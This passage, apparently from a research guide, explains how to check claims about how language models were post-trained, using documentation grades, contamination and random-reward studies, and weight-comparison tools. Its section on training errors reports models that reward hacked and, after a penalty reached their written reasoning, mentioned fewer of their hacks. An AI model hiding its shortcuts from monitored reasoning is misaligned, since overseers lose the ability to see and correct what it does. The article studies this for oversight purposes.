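| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | 0.46 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that RLHF does not worsen the distortion of style. But given the training recipe in Meta's paper, the Llama 3.1 pair is not evidence about RLHF in the narrow sense.

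Even with a correct label, the conclusion would have been poorly supported. The average ratio for OLMo rose about thirteenfold, but the test gave a p-value of 0.26. Because the test could not distinguish an increase that large from chance, it is poor evidence that any training method left style unchanged.

### Reports that cover several models

A technical report may describe its method accurately and still not apply to the model under study, as happened with InstructGPT. The same can happen with DeepSeek's report on R1, which is best known for its reinforcement learning. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models with "R1-Distill" in their names, which it made by running SFT on existing Qwen and Llama models with answers from R1. It did not apply reinforcement learning to them. A researcher who tests one of these models and credits reinforcement learning has mistaken R1's training for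 the smaller model's, although reinforcement learning did shape R1, the teacher.

Training differences within a model family can be less visible. For example, the smallest K2-Horizon model was trained without the final SFT, but its name doesn't show this. For a grade of B, the report must link the method to the particular model size and version.

### Missing parents on Hugging Face

Many downloadable models have no report. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Uploaders can name a model's parent in the "base_model" metadata field, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier mapping project, Model Atlas, which found that more than 60% of models on the site documented no parent. The Model Atlas team had to inspect the largest groups of related models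 by hand to fill in missing values, and Hugging Face once asked volunteers to propose additions.

The 60% is a share of repositories, most of which few people use, so it doesn't mean that most published comparisons involve a model of unknown origin. The figure matters more to researchers who collect hundreds of tuned models automatically and rely on the metadata to pair each with its base. They have to leave out the undocumented models, and those that remain may not be typical.

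An empty field doesn't mean that the uploader trained the model from scratch. As Bin Adil and Aamir write, a missing tag "is just missing". A claim of origin can also be false. In June 2024, other developers showed that Llama3-V was largely a copy of an existing model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Tools that compare weights can catch some of these cases.

Even when an uploader's tag names the correct parent model, it identifies only the starting weights. Two models with the same parent would have identical tags, though one may have been trained by SFT on a teacher model's answers and the other by reinforcement learning with a program scoring its answers. Without other documentation, the tag deserves at best a C for the parent and an E for the training method.

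### Training errors that developers find later

A developer can describe its plan honestly and still be wrong about what happened in the run. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google penalised a model in training for reward hacking, which means earning reward through shortcuts that don't do the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before its answers.

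Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the measurements, and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main passage. To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's writing, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view, and there the model mentioned hacking about as often throughout. The misplaced penalty is therefore the likely reason the model mentioned fewer of its hacks in the first run.

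An outsider with only the first and last checkpoints of that run and a description of the intended recipe would see the model discuss cheating much less. They might conclude that a penalty on cheating had made it more honest, which would be close to the opposite of the truth even though the description was sincere.

Similar errors have affected released models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reviews three incidents in which the process that scored Anthropic's models had access to their written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). The largest involved about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time.

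Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6 described a separate and much smaller error, which affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Anthropic disclosed the larger error later, in a risk report about Mythos, so a researcher who graded a record using only the system card would have missed it.

Redwood Research argues that someone at Anthropic could probably have caught the larger error by reading 100 random inputs to the reward function. The arithmetic supports this. If 8% of inputs contain the reasoning, the chance that a random 100 include at least one is

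$$1 - 0.92^{100} \approx 99.98\%$$

The chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of inputs is only about 1%. If a developer reports such checks, readers can reasonably rule out common errors, but not rare ones. Releasing the data and code, as grade A requires, lets outsiders look for both kinds, as long as the released code is the code that ran.

A known training error does not necessarily explain a model's behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, largely because of training pressure. He doubts that known training errors were the main source of that pressure. He thinks it more likely that the models do not separate their reasoning sharply from their answers, so training on the answers also changes the reasoning.

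### Transparency indices

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was about 41 points, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies that published weights were not always open about training. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26.

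The 17-point drop overstates the decline in disclosure, because the index team also changed the indicators, made several stricter and added companies that scored badly. Still, some companies did stop disclosing information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices when the team approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

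Training data was among the topics on which companies disclosed least. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, including its main sources of synthetic data and of new data written by people. Full answers would often reveal whether a tuned model was trained on another model's outputs, and which model that was. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

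A company's total score should not replace a grade on the scale above. The 100 indicators also cover energy use, usage policies and economic impact, so a company could score well while describing its post-training method only vaguely. Each score also covers only one flagship model. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and OpenAI's o3 among the models scored. Most of these now have successors, and the scores do not apply to them.

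The European Open Source AI Index (OSAI Index) is more useful for comparing a base model with its tuned version, because it assesses the two separately. Its 14 criteria include the openness of each model's data and of each model's weights. This separation helps with models such as Tülu 3 405B, for which the Allen Institute published the post-training data, but Meta had not published the pretraining data of the Llama 3.1 base. A researcher can therefore study the instruction data closely and still not know how many instructions the base had already seen.

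In the OSAI Index, the entries for the base model repeat those for the final model where the distinction between the two does not apply, so matching entries do not prove that two sets of documents exist. The version of 25 June 2025 is too old to include Olmo 3 or K2-Horizon.

Grade A records remain rare among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the training-data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

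### What EU law requires, and who can read it

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document how they train general-purpose AI models, including large language models. These duties, set out in Article 53, have applied since August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to meet them for models that were already on the market. Companies must produce three kinds of document, each for different readers.

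| Document | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Architecture, training methods, main design choices, data and compute | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
| Information for downstream companies | Capabilities, limits, technical requirements, type and origin of the data | Companies that build the model into their own products |
| Summary of training content | Main sources of data | The public |

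Only the technical documentation has to explain the training methods, and authorities must keep it confidential. For many models, then, a document exists that would show whether the developer used RLHF or DPO, but outside researchers have no right to see it. The public summary could point to a teacher model, because the Commission's template for it has a section on synthetic data.

The rules also leave gaps. Providers of open-source models with public weights do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for downstream providers unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that modify someone else's model can also fall outside the duties. Afdideh and colleagues note that the Act contains no technical definition of fine-tuning. The Commission's guidelines instead treat a company as a provider if its changes use more than one third of the original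 training compute.

Most post-training by outside companies probably stays far below that line. The SFT data for the Olmo 3 reasoning model had about 20 billion tokens, against up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining. If compute grows in proportion to tokens, one pass over the SFT data takes about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining. Afdideh and colleagues cite an objection by Hacker and Holweg that methods using very little compute can change a model's behaviour substantially, and SFT on this scale is a good example.

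### Why developers withhold details

In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, data or training method in detail, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason not to list their data sources. Wan and colleagues mention that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

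These reasons are much stronger for some details than for others. A rival could save time and money with a competitor's training data or reward design, but it would gain little from learning that a model went through SFT and then DPO, especially now that DeepSeek and Xiaomi publish their post-training procedures at length. The safety argument for withholding the names of training stages is also weak, since knowing them hardly helps someone who wants to misuse the model.

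Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the wide spread of scores to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. IBM's 95 points show that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may demand documentation before they buy, so their scores don't show that OpenAI or Google could disclose as much at the same cost. Wan and colleagues themselves treat the costs of transparency as an open question.

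Developers that disclose training mistakes can draw criticism they would have avoided by keeping quiet. Redwood Research thanked Anthropic for reporting its training errors, then used the reports to criticise the company's processes, describing them as inadequate in the headline.

Most comparisons of base and tuned models don't require a full release. For each checkpoint, a developer could name the parent, list the training stages in order, and state who or what wrote the example answers and what determined the reward. A page with these details would raise many models from grade C to grade B without exposing any data or code.

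## Checking whether the base model is really a base model

Even a complete record of post-training doesn't show what the base model learned beforehand. Developers decide what to call a base model, and no rule limits what it may be trained on. They often add instructions and reasoning in midtraining, and the training data can also include chatbot text copied from the web and test questions from public benchmarks. If a base model was trained on such data, a researcher who overlooks this will misjudge what post-training added.

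### Where developers put the label

Developers apply the label "base" at different points in training. The Olmo 3 base is the checkpoint that comes out of pretraining, midtraining and a further stage on long documents. InternLM2 has two candidate base models. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 released checkpoints, uses internlm2-base-7b because the model card of the SFT version names it as the parent. The other candidate, internlm2-7b, received additional pretraining, and the SFT model does not descend from it. Some models have no released base to test, as Ettinger and colleagues point out for Qwen 3 32B.

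The choice of checkpoint matters more as midtraining grows. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), coding models such as GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder-Next are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens of long documents and records of agents at work. Ordinary pretraining text contains almost no such records, so the measured improvement in agent skills from post-training could be very different depending on whether the starting checkpoint is from before or after midtraining.

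A model can also be trained on instructions during pretraining, with no separate instruction-tuning stage. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates and matched them to web documents. A language model then filled in the templates and took at least 80% of each answer's text from the document, producing more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers. Models pretrained from scratch on these pairs alone gave better responses than models pretrained on the same number of tokens of ordinary documents. A developer could truthfully call such a model "pretrained only", although all its training data consisted of instructions and answers.

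### Instruction data in Olmo 3

For most models, outsiders can only guess how much material of this kind the base model has seen. Olmo 3 is an exception because the Allen Institute published the data. The table groups the sources in Olmo 3's midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens.

| Material | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
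| Synthetic questions with answers | 13.9 |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3 |
| Instructions with answers | 6.1 |

The last three rows make up about 28% of the mix. Some of the synthetic mathematics also consists of problems with solutions, so the total share of question-and-answer text is higher. Within the instruction data, 1.1 billion tokens come from an expanded version of the Tülu 3 SFT set, and 5 billion come from Flan, a collection of research tasks rewritten as instructions.

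Instructions and reasoning total 14.4 billion tokens. The long-document stage adds 50 billion tokens for the 7B model, about two thirds of which come from the midtraining mix. If that sample kept the same proportions, it added another 4.8 billion tokens of instructions and reasoning. The 7B base would then have been trained on about 19 billion such tokens before post-training began, nearly as many as the roughly 20 billion in the SFT data of the Olmo 3 reasoning model. They are a tiny fraction of the training text, but they come at the end, and Ettinger and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

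Much of this text comes from other developers' tuned models. GPT-4o mini rewrote Reddit discussions as multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced some of the reasoning. In effect, the Olmo 3 base model has already gone through some offline distillation. Any behavior it shares with a tuned model may have come from the models that produced this text.

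The added data also changed the base model's scores. Ettinger and colleagues trained on one of their trial mixes with and without the instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Including the data raised the average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. A comparison that starts from the released base model excludes those 5.6 points in mathematics from the measured effect of post-training, although they come from a kind of data usually associated with post-training.

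This history is not obvious from the Olmo 3 base model's outputs. In a small trial, the team kept the special chat markers in the Tülu 3 data, and the resulting model wrote them into its answers. The scoring software could no longer read those answers, so accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43% to zero. Accuracy was 46.02% with a chat layout in ordinary text. The developers removed the chat layout entirely and separated messages with blank lines. A base model that never produces a chat marker may therefore still have been trained on millions of conversations.

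### Qwen2.5 answers questions without a template

Alibaba describes the training data of its Qwen2.5 models but has not released it, so researchers have had to test the models' behaviour instead. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics problems without a template or instruction. They used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each output answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the team called it a "nearly pure base model". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when given a template with an instruction to answer.

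Qwen2.5-Math-7B also scored best without a template, averaging 38.2% over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 23.8% when the prompt included four worked examples. Liu and colleagues note that the pretraining data for the Qwen2.5-Math models included question-and-answer pairs from chat data. They suspect that Alibaba joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the whole text, which would make the base model "SFT-like". This explanation fits the results, but outsiders cannot inspect the data to confirm it.

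Claims about reinforcement learning depend heavily on the model's starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 7.9% with the template from DeepSeek's R1 report and at 33.1% without a template. Given suitable training problems, reinforcement learning brought it to about 40% in either case. The apparent gain is therefore about 32 points with the template and 7 without it, and most of the larger gain is recovery from an unsuitable template.

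Liu and colleagues also checked for the "aha moment", in which a model stops and corrects itself. Many people had credited this behaviour to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the parent of R1-Zero, already wrote such passages, so reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour. It could have strengthened it, because the passages became more frequent after training.

### Test questions in the training data

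A base model's training data may also include the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem from several mathematics benchmarks and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
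| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama, although the truncated problems often lacked the information needed to solve them. The contrast between old and new benchmarks is the best evidence here, because a model that was simply good at guessing how mathematics problems end should have completed some of the newer ones too. However, some of these sets are small. For example, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 20% is six problems.

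### Random rewards

In 2025, researchers found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B even when they gave rewards at random instead of having a program check the answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports gains on MATH-500 of 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse.

Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to contamination, meaning that the test problems were in Qwen's pretraining data. To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems from random numbers. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers ruined its performance. But the two experiments also differed in how they rewarded answers. The new problems had long decimal answers, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers,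 whereas the usual reward is all or nothing.

They also suggest how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and raises the probability of those with above-average rewards. It also limits, or clips, how far an update can move a token's probability $p$, with limits of

$$0.8\,p \quad\text{and}\quad 1.2\,p$$

in their example. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so this limit never takes effect. For a token at 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and both can. Random rewards push in both directions, but this asymmetry leaves a net push towards tokens that were already very likely, such as those of a memorised solution.

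Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this account. They calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything, and found that random rewards also improved Llama and QwQ models. They argue that random rewards accidentally reinforce fewer wrong answers when a model is already accurate. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that such training makes Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

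A later experiment points to midtraining. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from just 5 billion tokens into midtraining. They trained both on the same sets of answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set.

| Who wrote the answers | Average gain, earlier checkpoint | Average gain, later checkpoint |
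|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The test problems were synthetic, so leaked benchmark questions cannot be the whole explanation. The quality of the answers cannot be either, because both checkpoints learned from the same ones. The later checkpoint rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the best result from 16 random runs depends a good deal on luck. The averages are better evidence, and the later checkpoint does better on them in both rows.

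In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, a later midtraining checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. Without that instruction, it never got above 23%. The training text contained no mathematics problems, so the model must have drawn on abilities it already had.

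The causes remain in dispute, and the studies used different prompts, models and settings. But in all of them, the gain depended heavily on the base model. A researcher who trains Qwen2.5 with a new reward and sees a gain of 20 points on MATH-500 can't attribute it to the reward without also training with random rewards, testing on a benchmark newer than the model and repeating the experiment on a second model family. Base models matched on initial score can also gain very different amounts from the same training. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

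### Base models that recite benchmarks

Some recent base models reproduce far more than the end of a test question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested four Chinese base models on 20 benchmarks in November 2026. Each prompt contained a test question, usually after a few solved examples. The researchers turned off the signals that normally end an answer, let the model write up to the output limit, and searched the text for other questions from the same test set. They counted a question only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer, with no differences except in capitalization and spacing.

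The clearest case involved HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one problem and then wrote out the next four in order with their official solutions, including the original's misspelling "examble". Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the same misspelled problem.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | Hy3-preview-Base | MiMo-V2.5-Base | ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
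| HumanEval reproduced | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K reproduced | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main reproduced | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average with reproduced items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

The last row gives what Qin and colleagues call the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE falls from first place to last, and MiMo from second to third. This is strong evidence that the original ranking is unreliable, but it does not establish that ERNIE is the weakest model, because the adjustment also removes credit for problems that a model could have solved without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100% to 3.66%, or six problems out of 164. Those six are the only ones it did not reproduce, and it solved them all, but six problems are too few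 to measure its programming ability.

Matches can also arise without a leak. WinoGrande consists of paired sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models reproduced 12% to 15% of the benchmark, and the team does not count this as evidence of contamination. The strict matching rule can also miss leaks, so a result of zero does not prove that the training data were clean. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which uses the same problems as HumanEval with different reference solutions.

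### A tuned model in the role of the base

Researchers sometimes use a model as a base even though they know it isn't one. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of English and Czech texts and compared the style of each continuation with the human original. They list GPT-3.5-turbo in completion mode among their models, but warn that it is "not a true base model" because it had undergone RLHF. In their results, they still call it the base model when comparing it with its chat version, and describe it as the only base model they could examine in detail for Czech.

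The general English finding, that base models often imitate human style better, also draws on davinci-002 and the Llama 3.1 405B base, so it does not depend on this case. The GPT-3.5 comparison, however, is between two tuned versions, with fiction changing style between completion and chat mode while press and academic texts stayed much the same. The study has no usable base model for Czech, so its finding that the completion and chat versions were about equally far from human style overall does not show what instruction tuning does to Czech. Milička and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they remark that no truly functional base model exists for the language.

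They prefer davinci-002 as a base because they cannot rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, learned from text written by other language models. That is a sensible reason to favour an older model, but OpenAI has not published davinci-002's training data, so they cannot rule it out for davinci-002 either.

### Which way the error runs

An already tuned base usually makes post-training look less important than it is. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) contains figures that illustrate the size of the error. The researchers subtracted the weights of a Qwen2.5 base from those of its instruction-tuned version and added the difference back to the base in steps. On a measure of how badly a model samples from a requested distribution, the base scored 0.198, the halfway model 0.291 and the fully tuned model 0.459. The full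 effect of tuning is

$$0.459 - 0.198 = 0.261$$

If a developer had released the halfway model as the base, a researcher would have measured

$$0.459 - 0.291 = 0.168$$

and missed 36% of the effect. Instruction data in midtraining would not move the weights along exactly this path, so the percentage is only an illustration.

Leaked test questions can shrink the measured effect too. ERNIE's base already scores 100% on HumanEval, so no post-training could raise that score.

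But leaked test data can also exaggerate the measured effect of post-training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they included five copies of the GSM8K test set and of MBPP, a programming benchmark, in the first 2 billion tokens. By the end of this pretraining, the contaminated models scored about the same as the clean ones. After SFT or GRPO on clean data, the contaminated models scored more than 2 points higher than the clean ones in almost every case, and 4 points higher in one. If post-training truly adds 20 points, a 4-point inflation would make the gain look like 24, even though the base model's score showed no sign of the leak.

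After SFT, the advantage appeared only on the leaked benchmarks, but after GRPO a smaller advantage also appeared on related benchmarks that had not leaked. A researcher who compares SFT with reinforcement learning on a contaminated base model may therefore conclude that the model learned different things from each method, when the results differ because of how each method interacts with the leaked data.

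### Checks a reader can run

Together, the following checks can expose many models wrongly described as base models, but none of them can prove that a model really is one. The first requires only reading, and the others work on any model with downloadable weights.

1. Read the developer's description of the data. Terms such as "midtraining", "annealing", "synthetic" and "question-answer pairs" are worth searching for. If the description does not mention instruction data, its absence remains unproven.

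2. Let the model write freely. Give it the opening of a news story or a recipe, sample at temperature 1 with no stopping signals, and read a few hundred outputs. Frequent offers of help or turns between a user and an assistant suggest that the model has read many conversations. A few prove little, because the web now contains plenty of chatbot text.

3. Ask several hundred questions without a template and count how many outputs are answers rather than continuations, as Liu and colleagues did. The same test on a model with published data, such as Olmo 3, gives the number some context. Then repeat it with the tuned model's chat template. If the base ends its answers with the correct chat marker, it has probably seen that template in training. A poor score with the template may only mean that the format is unfamiliar.

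4. Give the model the first 60% of some benchmark questions, always take the most likely next token, and count exact completions. Include a benchmark published after the model. Small samples leave room for doubt. If a model could complete 3% of a benchmark's questions, a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$.

5. Let the model continue past its answer to a test question and search the output for other questions from the set. Leave out benchmarks with paired questions, such as WinoGrande.

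6. Test for leaks again after post-training, using a rewritten version of the benchmark. For GSM8K, Kocyigit and Yildirim used GSMPlus, which alters the original problems. If the tuned model has improved much more on the original than on the altered version, a leak is a likely reason.

When a base model fails these checks, a researcher can still report what post-training changed relative to that checkpoint, as long as the conclusion does not treat it as untuned. An earlier checkpoint is a better baseline if the developer has released one. With Olmo 3, for example, a researcher can start the comparison from the checkpoint before midtraining.

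## Testing a training claim against weights and outputs

Once researchers have found the developer's account and checked the base model, they can test parts of that account on the tuned model. Some tests compare weights, some use the probabilities a model assigns to text supplied by the tester, and some use only the text the model writes. These tests are good at establishing which model the training started from. They are much worse at identifying the training method, and they can identify a teacher model or a dataset only under favourable conditions.

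| Question | Test | Access needed | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is the parent? | Compare weights | Weights of both models | The training method and any teacher |
| Which model is the parent? | Compare answers to selected questions | Text from the tuned model, probabilities from the suspected parent | Whether the model inherited weights or learned from the parent's outputs |
| What kind of update? | Count unchanged weights | Weights from just before and just after the stage | The algorithm |
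| Which teacher? | Compare probabilities of candidate teachers' texts | Probabilities from the model and an earlier relative, full texts from the teachers | Teachers outside the list |
| Which data? | Test for membership | Probabilities, candidate examples and comparable unused ones | The stage at which the model saw the data |

### Does the tuned model descend from the stated base?

Post-training starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little. Models that start from separate random weights end up with almost uncorrelated ones, even if they share an architecture. A comparison of weights can therefore reveal descent without running either model. Bin Adil and Aamir built modelDNA to automate this for Hugging Face, where many uploaders name no parent. The software proceeds in six steps:

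1. For each large weight matrix, it picks 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers. The positions depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so two models of the same shape supply numbers from identical places. A 7B model requires a download of 100 to 300 MB instead of about 15 GB.
2. It calculates the standard deviation of the weights in each layer. This gives a curve from the first layer to the last, and the software correlates the curves of the two models.
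3. It treats the sampled numbers as two long vectors, $a$ and $b$, and calculates their cosine similarity, $a\cdot b/(\|a\|\,\|b\|)$. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and close to 0 for unrelated ones.
4. It compares the models' normalisation factors and biases, which are short enough to read in full.
5. It compares the 32 largest singular values of selected matrices. These measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in its main directions, and they stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the matrix.
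6. A logistic model turns the four similarities into a probability of descent. The software reports a match from 0.90 upwards and treats 0.50 to 0.90 as suggestive. Where it cannot calculate a similarity, it fills in the average for unrelated pairs.

The cosine is the easiest of these measures to interpret. With about half a million sampled numbers, chance similarities between unrelated models are of the order of $1/\sqrt{524{,}288} \approx 0.0014$. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. If fine-tuning adds a change that is 2% as long as the original weight vector and points in an unrelated direction, the cosine is

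$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.02^2}} \approx 0.9998$$

which is the value that Bin Adil and Aamir report for Nous-Hermes, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B. The software named the right parent but mistook the model for a compressed copy, because so little had changed.

#### How far to trust a match

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose parents the developers had documented. They set two difficult cases aside in advance. The software matched each of the other 13 to the right parent out of eight candidates, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached a score of 0.90. With samples this small, the true rate of false matches could be almost 3% and the rate of missed parents about 21% (95% bounds), even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't.

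The lowest score among the 13 was 0.943, for the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2B. Most comparisons use official instruction-tuned models like this one, so this score matters more than the near-perfect scores of community fine-tunes. The highest score for an unrelated pair was 0.660, which falls inside the range from 0.50 to 0.90 that Bin Adil and Aamir describe as empty.

The 107 pairs also don't test the hardest case, which is choosing between two closely related base models. Mistral 7B, for example, has versions 0.1 and 0.3, and a fine-tune of one resembles both. When two candidates from one family score within 0.03 of each other, the software reports a tie. A researcher who needs to know which of the two was fine-tuned may therefore still have to rely on the model card.

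A failure to match two models is weak evidence that they were trained independently. SOLAR-10.7B, one of the two cases set aside, was built from a 32-layer model that its developers expanded to 48 layers. The software reported no match because it compares models layer by layer.

Merged models have several parents. K2-Horizon, for example, combines the weights of five specialists. A merged model's sampled weights $y$ are roughly a weighted sum of the parents' samples $x_i$, with weights that add up to one. The parents share a base $x_0$ and are nearly identical, so a direct regression would be unstable. Bin Adil and Aamir subtract the base first and fit

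$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \beta_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

The creator of Monarch-7B had published the proportions 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the fit gave 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The fit works only if the tester lists the right candidate parents. In another case, the true parent was missing from the list, and the fit assigned a weight of 0.44 to a grandparent.

#### The Pangu and Reflection-70B disputes

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and found a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer spreads of their attention weights. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen, and the repository with the analysis went offline. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, people argued about the figure for days before anyone compared it with the values for unrelated models, which range from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

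Against that background, 0.927 is a good reason to investigate, and it is above the 0.9 that HonestAGI gives for known descendants. But it rests on one kind of measurement, and a typical range for unrelated pairs does not provide a false-positive rate. Readers would also need to know how many models the group had compared, because the best match from many comparisons is more likely to be high by chance than the result of a single comparison. Where the shapes of the two models allow it, a high cosine similarity between sampled weights would be much harder to explain without shared ancestry. No neutral party was able to rerun the analysis during the dispute.

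The claims about Reflection-70B, promoted in September 2024 as a breakthrough fine-tune, were discredited more quickly. According to Bin Adil and Aamir's brief account, other developers subtracted its weights from those of known models and found that the claims did not hold up. Subtracting weights can show which model a fine-tune started from and how much training changed it, but testing a claimed benchmark score still requires running the model.

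#### Disguised weights and the direction of descent

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle the hidden units inside each layer. The model computes exactly the same outputs, but its weights no longer line up with the parent's. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, avoid the problem by comparing products of matrices. If $P$ is the shuffle, the matrix that leads into the hidden units becomes $PW_{\text{in}}$ and the one that leads out becomes $W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}$. Their product is

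$$W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,W_{\text{in}} = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

so the shuffle cancels out. Thakur and Khoury remove a component that independently trained models also share, then average the cosine similarity over all layers. On four public pairs of base and tuned models, shuffling removed more than 93% of the ordinary cosine and left their score unchanged.

One study compared Llama 2 7B with three known descendants and seven unrelated models of the same shape. Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which went through long further pretraining, scored only 0.336, but no unrelated model scored above 0.0004. The gap is convincing, but the formal evidence is weaker because, with only seven unrelated models for calibration, the procedure cannot produce a p-value below 1/8.

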